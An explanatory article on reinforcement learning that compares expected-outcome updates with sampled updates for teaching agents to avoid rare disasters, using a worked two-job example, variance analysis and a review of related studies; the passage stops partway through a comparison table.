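# Expected-outcome updates and sampled rollouts for teaching agents to avoid rare disasters

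## What is the difference between an expected-outcome update and a sampled one?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes their interaction as a loop. The agent observes a *state*, a description of its current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then produces a *reward*, a single number, and a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of probabilities for the actions available in each state. A *rollout* is one trial from start to finish, with every action and outcome drawn at random.

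The agent tries to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, often with later rewards discounted. Any single return depends on luck, so the theory uses averages. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The value of an action in a state is the average return when the agent takes that action once and follows its policy afterward. The agent rarely knows these values and has to estimate them. A learned estimate of either kind of value is called a *critic*.

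Training makes many small changes to the agent, called updates. A *sampled update* is computed from the outcome that occurred, while an *expected-outcome update* is computed from the average over the possible actions or outcomes, weighted by their probability. For most tasks, the choice between them mainly affects how fast the agent learns. It matters more when one outcome is very rare and very harmful, because an agent can go through many trials without encountering the outcome that is the best reason to avoid an action.

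### The two jobs

Suppose an agent chooses one of two jobs on each trial. The safe job always gives a reward of 1. The fast job gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/1,000 it also causes a loss of 5,000. The fast job's average reward is 2 − 5,000/1,000 = −3, so the safe job is better by 4 per trial, even though the fast job gives twice the reward on 999 trials out of 1,000. The loss is a *rare disaster*, an outcome so bad that it changes which action is best despite its low probability.

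One way to learn here is to estimate what each job is worth and then pick the better one. The simplest rule for learning values from experience is the temporal-difference update:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

V(S) is the current estimate for state S, R is the reward that followed, S′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one available one step later. With the two jobs, the trial ends after a single reward, so there is no next state, and the rule moves a job's estimated value a fraction α of the way toward the reward.

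Suppose α = 0.1 and the estimate for the fast job starts at 0. On 999 trials out of 1,000, the reward is 2 and the sampled update raises the estimate to 0.2. On the remaining trial, the reward is −4,998 and the estimate drops to −499.8. The expected-outcome update replaces R with the average reward, −3, so it always moves the estimate to −0.3. Weighting the two sampled results by their probabilities also gives −0.3 (0.999 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 499.8). The two kinds of update therefore agree on average, but the sampled one nearly always moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

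Unlike the sampled update, the expected-outcome update requires the disaster's probability, 1/1,000. Sutton and Barto call an update that uses one successor state a "sample update" and one that uses the complete distribution of possible successors an "expected update". A model of the environment has to supply that distribution. If an action can have only one result, the two targets are the same. The updates can differ more as the number of possible outcomes, called the *branching factor*, increases.

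### Updating the policy directly

A second family of methods adjusts the policy's own parameters, written θ, without choosing actions by comparing their estimated values. These methods follow the *gradient*, which is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the average return J fastest. The policy-gradient theorem, as Sutton and Barto state it, is:

∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ q(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

Here μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, q(s, a) is the value of action a in that state, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing that action, and ∇π(a|s) describes how a small change in θ would alter that probability. In words, the policy should shift probability toward high-value actions, especially in states the agent visits often.

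The inner sum runs over every action the agent could have taken. An update that works the sum out in full is an *all-action policy gradient*. The classical algorithm, REINFORCE, uses only the action A that the agent took and the return G that it received:

θ ← θ + α G ∇π(A|S) / π(A|S)

Two substitutions turn the expected-outcome update into the sampled one. Multiplying and dividing each term of the inner sum by π(a|s) makes the sum an average over actions drawn from the policy, so it can be estimated from one sampled action. The true value q(s, a) is itself an average of returns, so one observed return can replace it. Each substitution adds noise but doesn't change the average update.

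With two jobs, a single parameter θ is enough. The probability of choosing the fast job is 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 the two jobs are equally likely. Increasing θ from there raises the fast job's probability at a rate of 1/4 and lowers the safe job's at the same rate. The full sum is (−3)(1/4) + (1)(−1/4) = −1, which moves θ toward the safe job. The REINFORCE update depends on what happens in the trial. Leaving out the step size, θ moves by −0.5 if the agent took the safe job, by +1 if it took the fast job and nothing went wrong, and by −2,499 if the disaster struck, which at even odds happens on one trial in 2,000.

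### Where the randomness comes from

That REINFORCE update depended on two random events, the agent's choice of job and the outcome of that job. We can average over either one and sample the other. When the agent is equally likely to pick either job, the possible changes to θ are as follows.

| What the update averages over | Possible changes to θ | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 (50%), +1 (49.95%), −2,499 (0.05%) | −1 |
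| The agent's choice | +0.25 (99.9%), −1,249.75 (0.1%) | −1 |
| The environment's outcome | −0.5 (50%), −1.5 (50%) | −1 |
| Both | −1 (always) | −1 |

The second row assumes that the agent can try both jobs from the same starting point and see one outcome of each, as it could in a simulator that allows resets. The update covers both actions but still points the wrong way 999 times in 1,000, because whether the disaster happens is determined after the agent chooses. In the third row, averaging only over outcomes is enough to make every possible update point toward the safe job.

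In longer tasks, the path by which the agent reaches a state is also random. Suppose the fast job is available only at a distant depot. An agent that rarely goes there has few chances to learn about the job, however it computes its updates. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the noise in a policy-gradient estimate into parts that come from the limited number of states the agent visits, the single action it takes in each, and the single path it follows afterward. In a long task, that path mixes the environment's outcomes with the agent's later choices. The example here has one job per trial, so the path contains only the environment's outcome, which makes the example easier to interpret than most real problems.

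Tasks also differ in what causes the danger. Tucker and colleagues mention Cliffworld, a small test problem in which one wrong step can send the agent over a cliff for a heavy penalty. The action causes the accident there, so knowing what each action is worth removes much of the luck. In the fast job, the danger comes from chance, since the same action turns out well 999 times and ruinously once.

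Cheng, Yan and Boots (2019) point out in *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* that averaging over actions requires only the policy, which the learner has, while averaging over what follows an action requires the environment's dynamics, which the learner usually doesn't have. Averaging over actions therefore still leaves it to chance whether a rare disaster appears in the sample. Averaging over outcomes would account for the disaster even when it isn't sampled, but someone has to know or estimate its probability.

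All four rows of the table have the same average. Averaging can reduce the noise of an unbiased estimate during learning and never adds to it, but it doesn't change the goal. If maximizing the average return is too risky for some purpose, an expected-outcome update doesn't fix that, because it still maximizes the average return.

The equality holds only for a single update from a given policy. Training involves many updates, and the current policy determines what the agent experiences next, so a run of lucky trials can lead a sampled learner to a policy that an averaging learner would not reach. The equality also assumes correct values. In practice, an all-action update takes its values from a critic, and a critic trained on data without the disaster will value the fast job at about 2. The full sum is then (2)(1/4) − (1)(1/4) = +0.25, which consistently pushes the policy toward the fast job,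 without any noise that might reveal the error.

### A short history of averaging

The underlying idea is older than reinforcement learning. C. R. Rao in 1945 and David Blackwell in 1947 independently proved the theorem behind *Rao-Blackwellization*, as Paxton (2026) recounts in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. This method replaces an unbiased estimate with its conditional average given part of the data. In simulation, the same method is called conditional Monte Carlo, which *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2019) traces to work by Hammersley and Handscomb in 1964. It simulates some of the random quantities and *marginalizes* the rest, replacing them with their average over all possible values. For the two jobs, that could mean drawing the agent's choice at random and then recording the average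 outcome, −3, whenever it chooses the fast job.

Policy gradients came close to this form from the start. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, gave the policy its own parameters and changed them along the gradient of expected reward. Its theorem already contains the average over actions. In 2001 Sutton and others began a paper arguing that an update should use that average directly. They coined the term "all-action" and planned to show its superiority in theory and in experiments, but never finished the paper. According to Petit and colleagues, researchers then mostly forgot the all-action form for more than a decade in favour of the single-action one.

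Meanwhile, the idea appeared in value learning. In 2009, van Seijen and co-workers studied Expected SARSA, which averages over the agent's possible next actions instead of using the one it took. The all-action policy gradient returned some years later under new names. *Mean Actor-Critic* (2017) updates the policy using the estimated values of all actions, including those the agent did not take. In *Expected Policy Gradients*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) proved that their version lowers the variance of the gradient estimate and reported that it needs little extra computation. Petit and colleagues then pointed out that such "expected" methods are conditional Monte Carlo, which they say nobody had stated before. According to Paxton, explicit Rao-Blackwellization has only begun to appear in language-model training.

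Most of this work judged the methods by gradient noise and benchmark scores. *Mean Actor-Critic* was competitive with leading methods on two control problems and six Atari games, and Petit and colleagues used simulated robots such as a one-legged hopper. Such scores are good evidence of how quickly an agent learns, but weak evidence of whether it learns to avoid something that goes wrong once in a thousand trials. Testing that requires measuring the avoidance directly.

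### Measuring learned aversion

*Learned aversion* is how reliably the trained agent avoids the dangerous option. The most direct measure is the choice rate, which is how often the agent takes the fast job after training. The disaster rate, the share of trials that end in disaster, is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure. For the two jobs, the disaster rate is the choice rate divided by 1,000. If an agent takes the fast job half the time, its disaster rate is 1 in 2,000, and a test of 1,000 trials has a 61% chance of showing no disaster. The same test would measure its choice rate to within about three percentage points.

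Average reward in testing is an even worse guide. An agent that always takes the fast job has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test trials without a disaster, in which case it scores 2 per trial, twice as much as an agent that has learned to avoid the fast job. Averages over several training runs can also mislead. If ten agents take the fast job 50% of the time on average, all ten may waver between the jobs, or five may always take the fast job and five may never take it. The second pattern is a real possibility when disasters are rare, because the runs differ in whether and when a disaster occurs.

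Choice rate and disaster rate describe the agent only after training, so the number of disasters during training is a separate measure. A sampled learner must go through at least one disaster before it can learn from its own experience that the fast job is dangerous, whereas a learner with the correct probabilities can compute the −3 without taking the job. Two agents may end up with the same choice rate after very different numbers of training disasters. In a simulator, the extra disasters only take up computing time, but an agent that learns on real jobs loses 5,000 in each one.

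## Why do agents trained on sampled outcomes learn badly about rare disasters?

An agent trained on sampled outcomes may go through a disaster and still not learn to avoid the next one, because later good luck can overwrite the lesson and some training methods shrink large losses before the agent learns from them. An agent can also make the opposite error and avoid a worthwhile option after one bad result. The safe job, worth 1 on average, and the fast job, worth −3, illustrate all three problems.

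### Missing the disaster

In 500 tries of the fast job, the chance of no disaster is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. An agent that sees no disaster gets an average reward of exactly 2, so it prefers the fast job. One disaster in 500 tries lowers the average to −8 and two lower it to −18, so no agent's average is close to the true value of −3.

The fast job's rewards have a standard deviation of about 158. The standard error of their average is 158 divided by the square root of the number of tries, so reducing it to 1 takes about 25,000 tries, including about 25 disasters. Ranking the two jobs correctly takes fewer tries. The safe job looks better once the fast job's observed average falls below 1, and a single disaster is enough to bring it below 1 if the agent has made fewer than 5,000 tries. After 3,000 tries, 95% of agents will have had at least one disaster. An agent can therefore learn to avoid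 the fast job well before it can estimate the job's average reward accurately, though 3,000 tries include three disasters on average.

Policy gradients face a similar limit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) contains a lemma about rewards that are zero except when a rare event happens. In any direction, the lemma limits the ratio of the average update to the typical size of a single update (the square root of the average squared update) to at most the square root of the event's probability. The lemma concerns rare successes, such as solving a problem that a language model seldom solves, but the algebra also holds for losses. If the agent takes each job half the time, the disaster strikes on 1 trial in 2,000, and the ratio for the disaster's share of the update is about 0.022. The agent would have to average about 2,000 trials before that signal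 was as large as the noise.

Waiting for a rare event also wastes training time, because a simulator that produces such events at their natural rate mostly shows the agent normal conditions, which it may already handle well. Frank's (2009) thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, gives the examples of a market crash, a failed network link, and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Frank's remedy was to make rare events more frequent in the simulator and correct for the change.

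A model of the losses can sometimes make up for the missing data. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) trains agents on the average of their worst outcomes, so only a few observations count. The method fits a curve from extreme value theory to the losses beyond a threshold and uses it to estimate the extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested it on a problem with a known solution and on hedging against rare market movements, and their results suggest that it is practical when relevant observations are scarce. It relies on moderate losses being informative about severe ones, which is plausible for markets. The fast job has no moderate losses, so there would be no data to fit the curve to until the first disaster.

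### Forgetting the disaster

Many agents use the temporal-difference update with a fixed step size, which gives recent rewards more weight than old ones instead of averaging them all equally. With a step size of 0.01, one disaster lowers the fast job's value from 2 to −48. Each clean try then closes 1% of the remaining gap to 2. After about 390 clean tries, the estimate is above 1, and the fast job looks better than the safe one again. Since disasters are 1,000 tries apart on average, the agent will often reach that point before the next disaster.

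| Step size | Value just after one disaster | Clean tries until the fast job looks better | Share of tries on which it looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −498 | 59 | 94% |
| 0.01 | −48 | 390 | 67% |
| 0.001 | −3 | 1,609 | 11% |

The last column assumes that the agent keeps taking the fast job whatever its estimate. A smaller step size gives the agent a longer memory but makes it slower to learn everything else. At 0.001, the agent needs almost 700 tries to correct half of an error, compared with 69 at 0.01. An expected-outcome update with the right probabilities avoids this trade-off because its target is always −3, so the estimate settles there at any of these step sizes.

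An agent also forgets a disaster more slowly if it avoids the fast job afterward. Suppose an agent usually picks the job with the higher estimate but chooses at random between the two jobs on one trial in ten. After a disaster it takes the fast job on only one trial in 20, so 390 tries without a disaster take about 7,800 trials. If the agent stores each value separately in a table, only trying the fast job can change that job's estimate.

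Neural networks lack this protection because one network holds the values of all states, and training it on some states shifts its output for the others. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described this problem in a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and trains on a store of past experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it become a tiny share of the training data. The network's estimates for the dangerous states then drift until the agent returns to those states. Increasing the penalty for the catastrophe doesn't help once the training data no longer contains examples of it.

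Their simplest demonstration was a game called Adventure Seeker. The agent stands on a hill and moves a small step up or down on each turn, with some random noise. Its reward is its height, but the episode ends if it falls off the edge. A good policy only has to climb when the agent is low and descend when it is near the top. The DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it began to climb on every turn and fell again.

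The remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It has its own permanent store of dangerous states and draws half of its training examples from there. When the DQN updates the value of an action, it uses this target:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated value of any action there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every agent with this "intrinsic fear" stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. The agents also scored higher in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, though they lost fewer lives in Asteroids and lost them about as often in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the catastrophes more often, which did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs a warning in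 the states that precede a catastrophe, while it can still change course.

Intrinsic fear preserves the memory of a disaster but doesn't estimate its odds, because half of the fear model's training examples are dangerous states no matter how rare disasters are. Suppose we treat arrival at the fast job as a state and let the agent take each job half the time. A well-trained fear model would then put the danger of the fast job at about two-thirds, whether the disaster happened once in 1,000 tries or once in a million. The proof that the fear penalty lowers average return only slightly assumes that the best policy rarely or never enters the danger zone, which is true of a cliff edge but not of a risk worth taking.

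A year later, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found the same forgetting in Pong. In *Trial without Error*, they treated the area near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe zone. One agent received a penalty for entering it that was larger than anything it could win in the game, yet its catastrophe rate never seemed to reach zero. To find out why, they counted how often another agent tried to enter the zone while a separate program blocked it. In normal training, this agent made 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing randomness by always taking its top-rated action didn't help (0.079 attempts). Switching off learning cut the rate to 0.003, and doing both cut it to 0. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic move still swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

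That result doesn't depend on luck, because entering the zone in Pong always brings the penalty. A sampled update and an expected-outcome update for the same move would be identical. Averaging over outcomes prevents a run of lucky tries from erasing what the agent learned from a disaster, but it can't stop a network from drifting once it no longer trains on the dangerous state.

### Clipping the disaster

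In many deep reinforcement-learning systems, larger rewards and losses produce larger updates. A single loss of 5,000 can disrupt much of what a network has learned, so designers often clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. If they clip at −10, the fast job gives 2 on 999 of 1,000 tries and −10 on the remaining one. Its average becomes about 1.99, almost twice that of the safe job. More data doesn't correct this error, and even a billion tries would only make the agent more certain that the fast job was better. The safe job comes out ahead only if the range allows losses of about 1,000 or more.

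An expected-outcome update can avoid the problem if it averages the outcomes before clipping. The average outcome is −3, which is within the range, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping each outcome before averaging gives 1.99 again.

The original DQN clipped both its rewards and its temporal-difference errors to the range from −1 to 1, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) recount in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn up to 1,600 points, for instance, but the DQN counted that as 1. Clipping the rewards makes both jobs' pay count as 1 and removes most of the fast job's loss, so the safe job happens to win, with an average of 1 against 0.998. Clipping only the errors does more damage, because each disaster can then lower the estimate by at most one step size, and the fast job's value settles at 1.999.

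Clipping rewards made it possible to use the same training settings for many games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledges that benefit but notes that clipping "radically changes the agent objective". If all the nonzero rewards are larger than 1, the agent maximizes how often it gets a reward, regardless of its size. Saunders and colleagues ran into this problem in Space Invaders, where they could not make the penalty for a catastrophe larger than the agent's possible winnings because their DQN used clipped rewards.

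Pop-Art, an alternative from van Hasselt and colleagues, rescales the learning targets instead of cutting them off. It tracks their mean and spread, and adjusts the network's last layer whenever these change so that its predictions stay the same. With a typical setting, no rescaled target can exceed 100 in size, however large the original was. The disaster still counts in proportion to its true severity, so in principle the ranking of the jobs stays the same. But the agent still has to experience the disaster to learn from it. Language-model training often normalizes rewards within a group of rollouts, which can also change how much one disaster counts.

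### The hot stove effect

Avoiding the fast job after a disaster is right when the penalty is 5,000 but wrong when it is 500, because the fast job then averages 1.5 and is better than the safe one. With a step size of 0.01, the first 500-point disaster still lowers the fast job's estimated value from 2 to −3. An agent that always picks the job with the higher estimate will never take the fast job again, so its estimate will stay 4.5 too low.

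In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a stove and then "would never jump even on a cold stove", as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. The effect arises because an agent that overestimates an option tries it more and discovers the error, while an agent that underestimates it stops trying it and so leaves the error uncorrected. A learner can therefore look risk-averse even though its goal doesn't penalize risk.

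An agent can come to underestimate an option without giving it up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. After the extra draws, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Over many learners, the final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of them end with a negative average, although the true value is zero. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable and fades as the number of draws increases. Learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability are right on average, but in Denrell's bell-curve model most of them still underestimate the option.

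Common algorithms show the same bias. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) analyzes epsilon-greedy learning, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally chooses at random. If a sure payoff and a symmetric gamble have the same average, the agent ends up choosing the sure payoff almost always. In simulations, agents also avoided lopsided gambles, though less strongly. The fast job is an extremely lopsided gamble, so most agents overrate it at first, and the hot stove effect begins only with the first disaster.

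Testing both versions of the fast job would show whether an agent's learned aversion depends on the job's expected outcome. An agent that drops any option after one large loss would always avoid the job after its first disaster, even when the loss was 500 and the job was worth taking. An agent that used expected-outcome updates with correct probabilities would avoid the job in the first version and take it in the second.

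Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable recall all protect against the hot stove effect by making a learner more willing to try risky options. These changes also make the learner more likely to persist with bad options. If an agent has a fixed step size, the occasional random tries that would correct an unfair estimate of −3 also erase a justified estimate of −48.

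### Learning the odds from experience

In 2004, the psychologists Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who sampled outcomes with people who were told the odds, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Each of 100 students faced three of six choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see a sample payoff, before making one choice for real money.

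In one problem, which resembled the two jobs, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the odds, but only 28% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the share who chose the option with the higher average differed by 36 percentage points between the groups. The pattern fits what psychologists call the description–experience gap, in which people act as if they give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

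Much of the problem is that learners see the rare event too seldom or not at all. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen too few losses took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

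Researchers have disputed how much people underweight rare events once unrepresentative samples are accounted for. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) trace the sampling-error explanation to Fox and Hadar (2006) and argue that the underweighting goes beyond it. For the fast job, sampling error alone would be enough, because about 99% of people who tried it seven times would never see the disaster. Stating the odds removes the sampling error, but people may still misjudge the average because they tend to overweight rare events they read about.

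Language models also favor gambles with rare losses when they learn from feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble that gave +1 90% of the time and −10 otherwise. After each choice, the model saw the outcomes of both options. The gamble's average is −0.1, yet the models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received its history. People took it 71% of the time. The models avoided the gamble right after a loss, but two trials later they chose almost as if the loss hadn't happened. A rule that picked whichever option had the better outcome on the previous trial matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's.

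In a larger study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 language models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs of each option. They also varied the order of the options and the explanation they asked for, which made 324 questions per model, and asked each question ten times.

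The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that always maximizes the average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs moved every leading model away from the ideal agent, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational models a great deal. Smaller open reasoning models also shifted substantially. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the groups.

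This gap is not clear evidence that the models neglect rare events. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model to the choices from payoff lists, three of the four leading conversational models appeared to give rare outcomes too much weight, the opposite of what Hertwig's students did. Ge and colleagues warn, however, against treating the fitted numbers as precise estimates. Some of the gap may also be sampling error, since a list of 20 payoffs has a 12% chance of omitting an outcome with a 10% probability. Many models did choose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20.

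Both language-model studies put the outcomes in the prompt of an already trained model, so they measure how a model uses a history it can read. The model might learn something different if the same outcomes changed its weights. No outcome in either study had a probability below 10%. At the fast job's odds, a list of 100 payoffs would leave out the disaster nine times in ten, and in those cases even a perfect reasoner with only that list would have no sign of the danger.

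## Which randomness can be averaged away, and how much noise does that remove?

Averaging over one source of randomness removes only the noise from that source. In the two-job example, nearly all the noise comes from the outcome of the fast job, so averaging over the agent's own choices removes almost none of it. If the agent's own random slip causes the disaster instead, the same averaging removes all the noise.

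### The Rao-Blackwell theorem

The usual measure of noise is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let X be a noisy quantity, such as the return from one trial, and let Y be something that partly determines it, such as the agent's choice of job. E[X|Y] is the average of X for a given Y. The law of total variance splits the variance of X into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(E[X|Y]) + E[Var(X|Y)]

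The first part measures how much the average of X changes with Y. The second measures how much X still varies when Y stays fixed.

To prove the law, let μ be the mean of X and let m = E[X|Y]. Then X − μ = (X − m) + (m − μ). Squaring both sides and averaging gives the two parts of the law plus a cross term, 2E[(X − m)(m − μ)]. For any fixed Y, m − μ is constant and X − m averages to zero, so the cross term is zero.

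The Rao-Blackwell inequality follows directly. Replacing X with m keeps the mean the same, because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. The variance falls by E[Var(X|Y)], which is zero if Y determines X and positive otherwise.

The original theorem, as Paxton states it, also requires Y to be a sufficient statistic, a summary that captures everything the data can reveal about the unknown quantity. Suppose we estimate a coin's probability of heads, p, from only the first of n flips, which gives an estimate with variance p(1 − p). The total number of heads is a sufficient statistic. Averaging the first flip over every order in which those heads could have come gives the share of heads in all n flips, which has variance p(1 − p)/n.

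The inequality holds without sufficiency, but sufficiency lets us compute the average without knowing p. A reinforcement learner has to get the probabilities it needs from its own policy or from a model of the environment.

### Splitting the noise in the two jobs

Suppose the policy picks the fast job 10% of the time. The average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. The law of total variance splits the noise as follows.

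| Source of noise | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice of job | 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² | 1.44 |
| The outcome of the fast job | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 5,000² | 2,497.50 |
| Total | | 2,498.94 |

Averaging over the outcome leaves a variance of 1.44. Averaging over the choice of job requires a return for both jobs. With a simulator that allows resets, the agent could try each job once per trial and record 0.9 times the safe job's reward plus 0.1 times the fast job's. The variance of that number is 249.75, about a tenth of the variance for an ordinary trial, but nearly all of the reduction comes from trying the fast job on every trial instead of one trial in ten. Ten ordinary trials also include one try of the fast job on average, and the mean of their returns has a variance of 249.89. For the same average number of fast-job tries, averaging over the choice lowers the variance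 by only 0.14.

The policy update behaves the same way. At 10%, the variance of the REINFORCE update is about 2,024, and the choice of job contributes 0.6 of that. Many algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a *baseline*, a typical return, from the observed return. Here a baseline can affect only the 0.6 from the choice of job, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how much the fast job's rewards vary.

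### When the agent's own slip causes the disaster

Now suppose the fast job is harmless unless the agent presses the wrong button, which always lowers the return by 5,000. The policy still picks actions at random, and it presses that button on one fast job in 1,000. The returns have the same distribution as before, with a variance of 2,498.94. But each action now has a fixed result: 1 for the safe job, 2 for the fast job done properly, and −4,998 for the fast job with the wrong button pressed. All of the variance comes from the agent's actions, so averaging over them gives 0.6 on every trial.

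This average is also much easier to compute, because the policy gives the probability of the slip and the agent can learn how bad the slip is from a single press. The catastrophe zone in Pong was this kind of danger.

In longer tasks, the states the agent visits also vary. Petit and colleagues use the law of total variance, conditioning on the state, to show that an exact sum over actions removes the variance within each state but not the variance between states.

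An agent can also average over part of the environment and sample the rest. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated search-and-rescue robot that can't fully observe its surroundings. The planner samples the robot's path and, for each sampled path, keeps a probability distribution over landmark positions and the probability that a victim is behind each door. It then calculates expected rewards from a weighted sum over a few chosen values, because drawing one random value would bring the noise back. The planner earned higher rewards than purely sampling-based planners within the same computing budget.

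Sampling some of the randomness and averaging over the rest requires a formula for updating the averaged part once the sampled part is fixed. If a disaster depended on something in the averaged part, such as the contents of a room, every estimate would include its probability, however rare the disaster was. A rare disaster that depended on the sampled path would still be missing from most samples.

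### When a critic supplies the average

An agent without a resettable simulator can get its action values from a critic. The policy update then contains no outcome noise, but the critic has to learn from sampled outcomes, so the noise causes errors in the critic's estimates.

Suppose a critic averages the outcomes of N tries of the fast job, collected while the policy picks that job 10% of the time. The all-action update based on this critic has a variance of 202.3/N. Collecting those N tries takes about 10N trials, and averaging the REINFORCE updates from the same trials gives a variance of 202.4/N, so the critic removes almost no extra noise.

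A critic does have the advantage of being able to reuse old data, because the value of each job doesn't depend on the policy. In longer tasks, an action's value depends on what the agent does next, so the data become outdated as the policy changes.

Petit and colleagues derive limits on the average squared error of both estimates. For REINFORCE, the limit is L + Mξ. L is the noise that would remain if the agent knew every action's value, M reflects how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, and ξ is a limit on the noise in the observed returns. For an all-action estimate that samples N actions in each state, the limit is:

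Mε + (L + Mεd)/N

Here ε is the critic's average squared error and d is the number of policy parameters. Sampling more actions shrinks the second term but leaves Mε unchanged. Petit and colleagues measured the error on a simulated pendulum and found that it fell in proportion to 1/N toward a level above zero. They attribute the remaining error to the critic.

A learned critic replaces the noise ξ with the error ε. For the two jobs, ξ is about 2,500. A critic trained without any disasters values the fast job at 2 instead of −3, and its ε is only 2.25. That is about a thousand times smaller than the noise from sampled returns, yet the critic's update is +0.09 when the true gradient is −0.36. We would have to average about 10,000 REINFORCE updates to match the squared error of this one wrong update. Squared error is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will learn to avoid disaster, because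 an estimate with a low error can still always point toward it.

Petit and colleagues also examine a critic's bias, which can speed learning up if it points in the direction of the true gradient and slow it down if it points the opposite way. The policy still improves on average if the bias is small compared with the gradient. In the example, the bias is +0.45 and the gradient is −0.36, so the bias reverses the update. Their proof also assumes that the average return is a concave function of the parameters, but even for the two jobs it follows an S-shaped curve.

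### When the averaged estimate stays unbiased

An averaged estimate is unbiased if it uses the true probabilities and the values it averages are unbiased. Trying every action in a resettable simulator gives unbiased values. Petit and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation and doesn't work with data collected in advance.

A critic with the right form can also meet the requirement. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient is unbiased when the critic is linear in "compatible features", the derivatives of the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. With two jobs, such a critic has one adjustable weight, w, and rates the fast job at 0.9w and the safe job at −0.1w. When w is −4, the ratings are −3.6 and 0.4, exactly how far each job's value lies from the average of 0.6. The agent still has to learn w from experience, and if the data contain no disaster, w will settle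 at +1. Petit and colleagues note that complex critics such as neural networks can't easily satisfy the condition.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't introduce bias as long as the baseline is independent of the action (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). For the two jobs, a baseline b changes the average update by −(0.1 × 0.9b − 0.9 × 0.1b), which is zero. Bias can still arise if the algorithm then transforms the estimate, for example by dividing a noisy gradient by its own length.

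This table compares the main methods for a danger like the fast job, where the environment determines whether the disaster happens. It includes *importance weighting*, which makes the disaster more common in a simulator and multiplies each result by its true probability divided by the probability used for sampling.

| Method | What it averages over | What it needs to know | Does it remove the disaster's noise? |
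|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | Nothing | The policy | No |
| Expected SARSA | The next action | The policy and estimated action values | No |
| All-action policy gradient with a try of each action | The current action | The policy, plus a resettable simulator | No |
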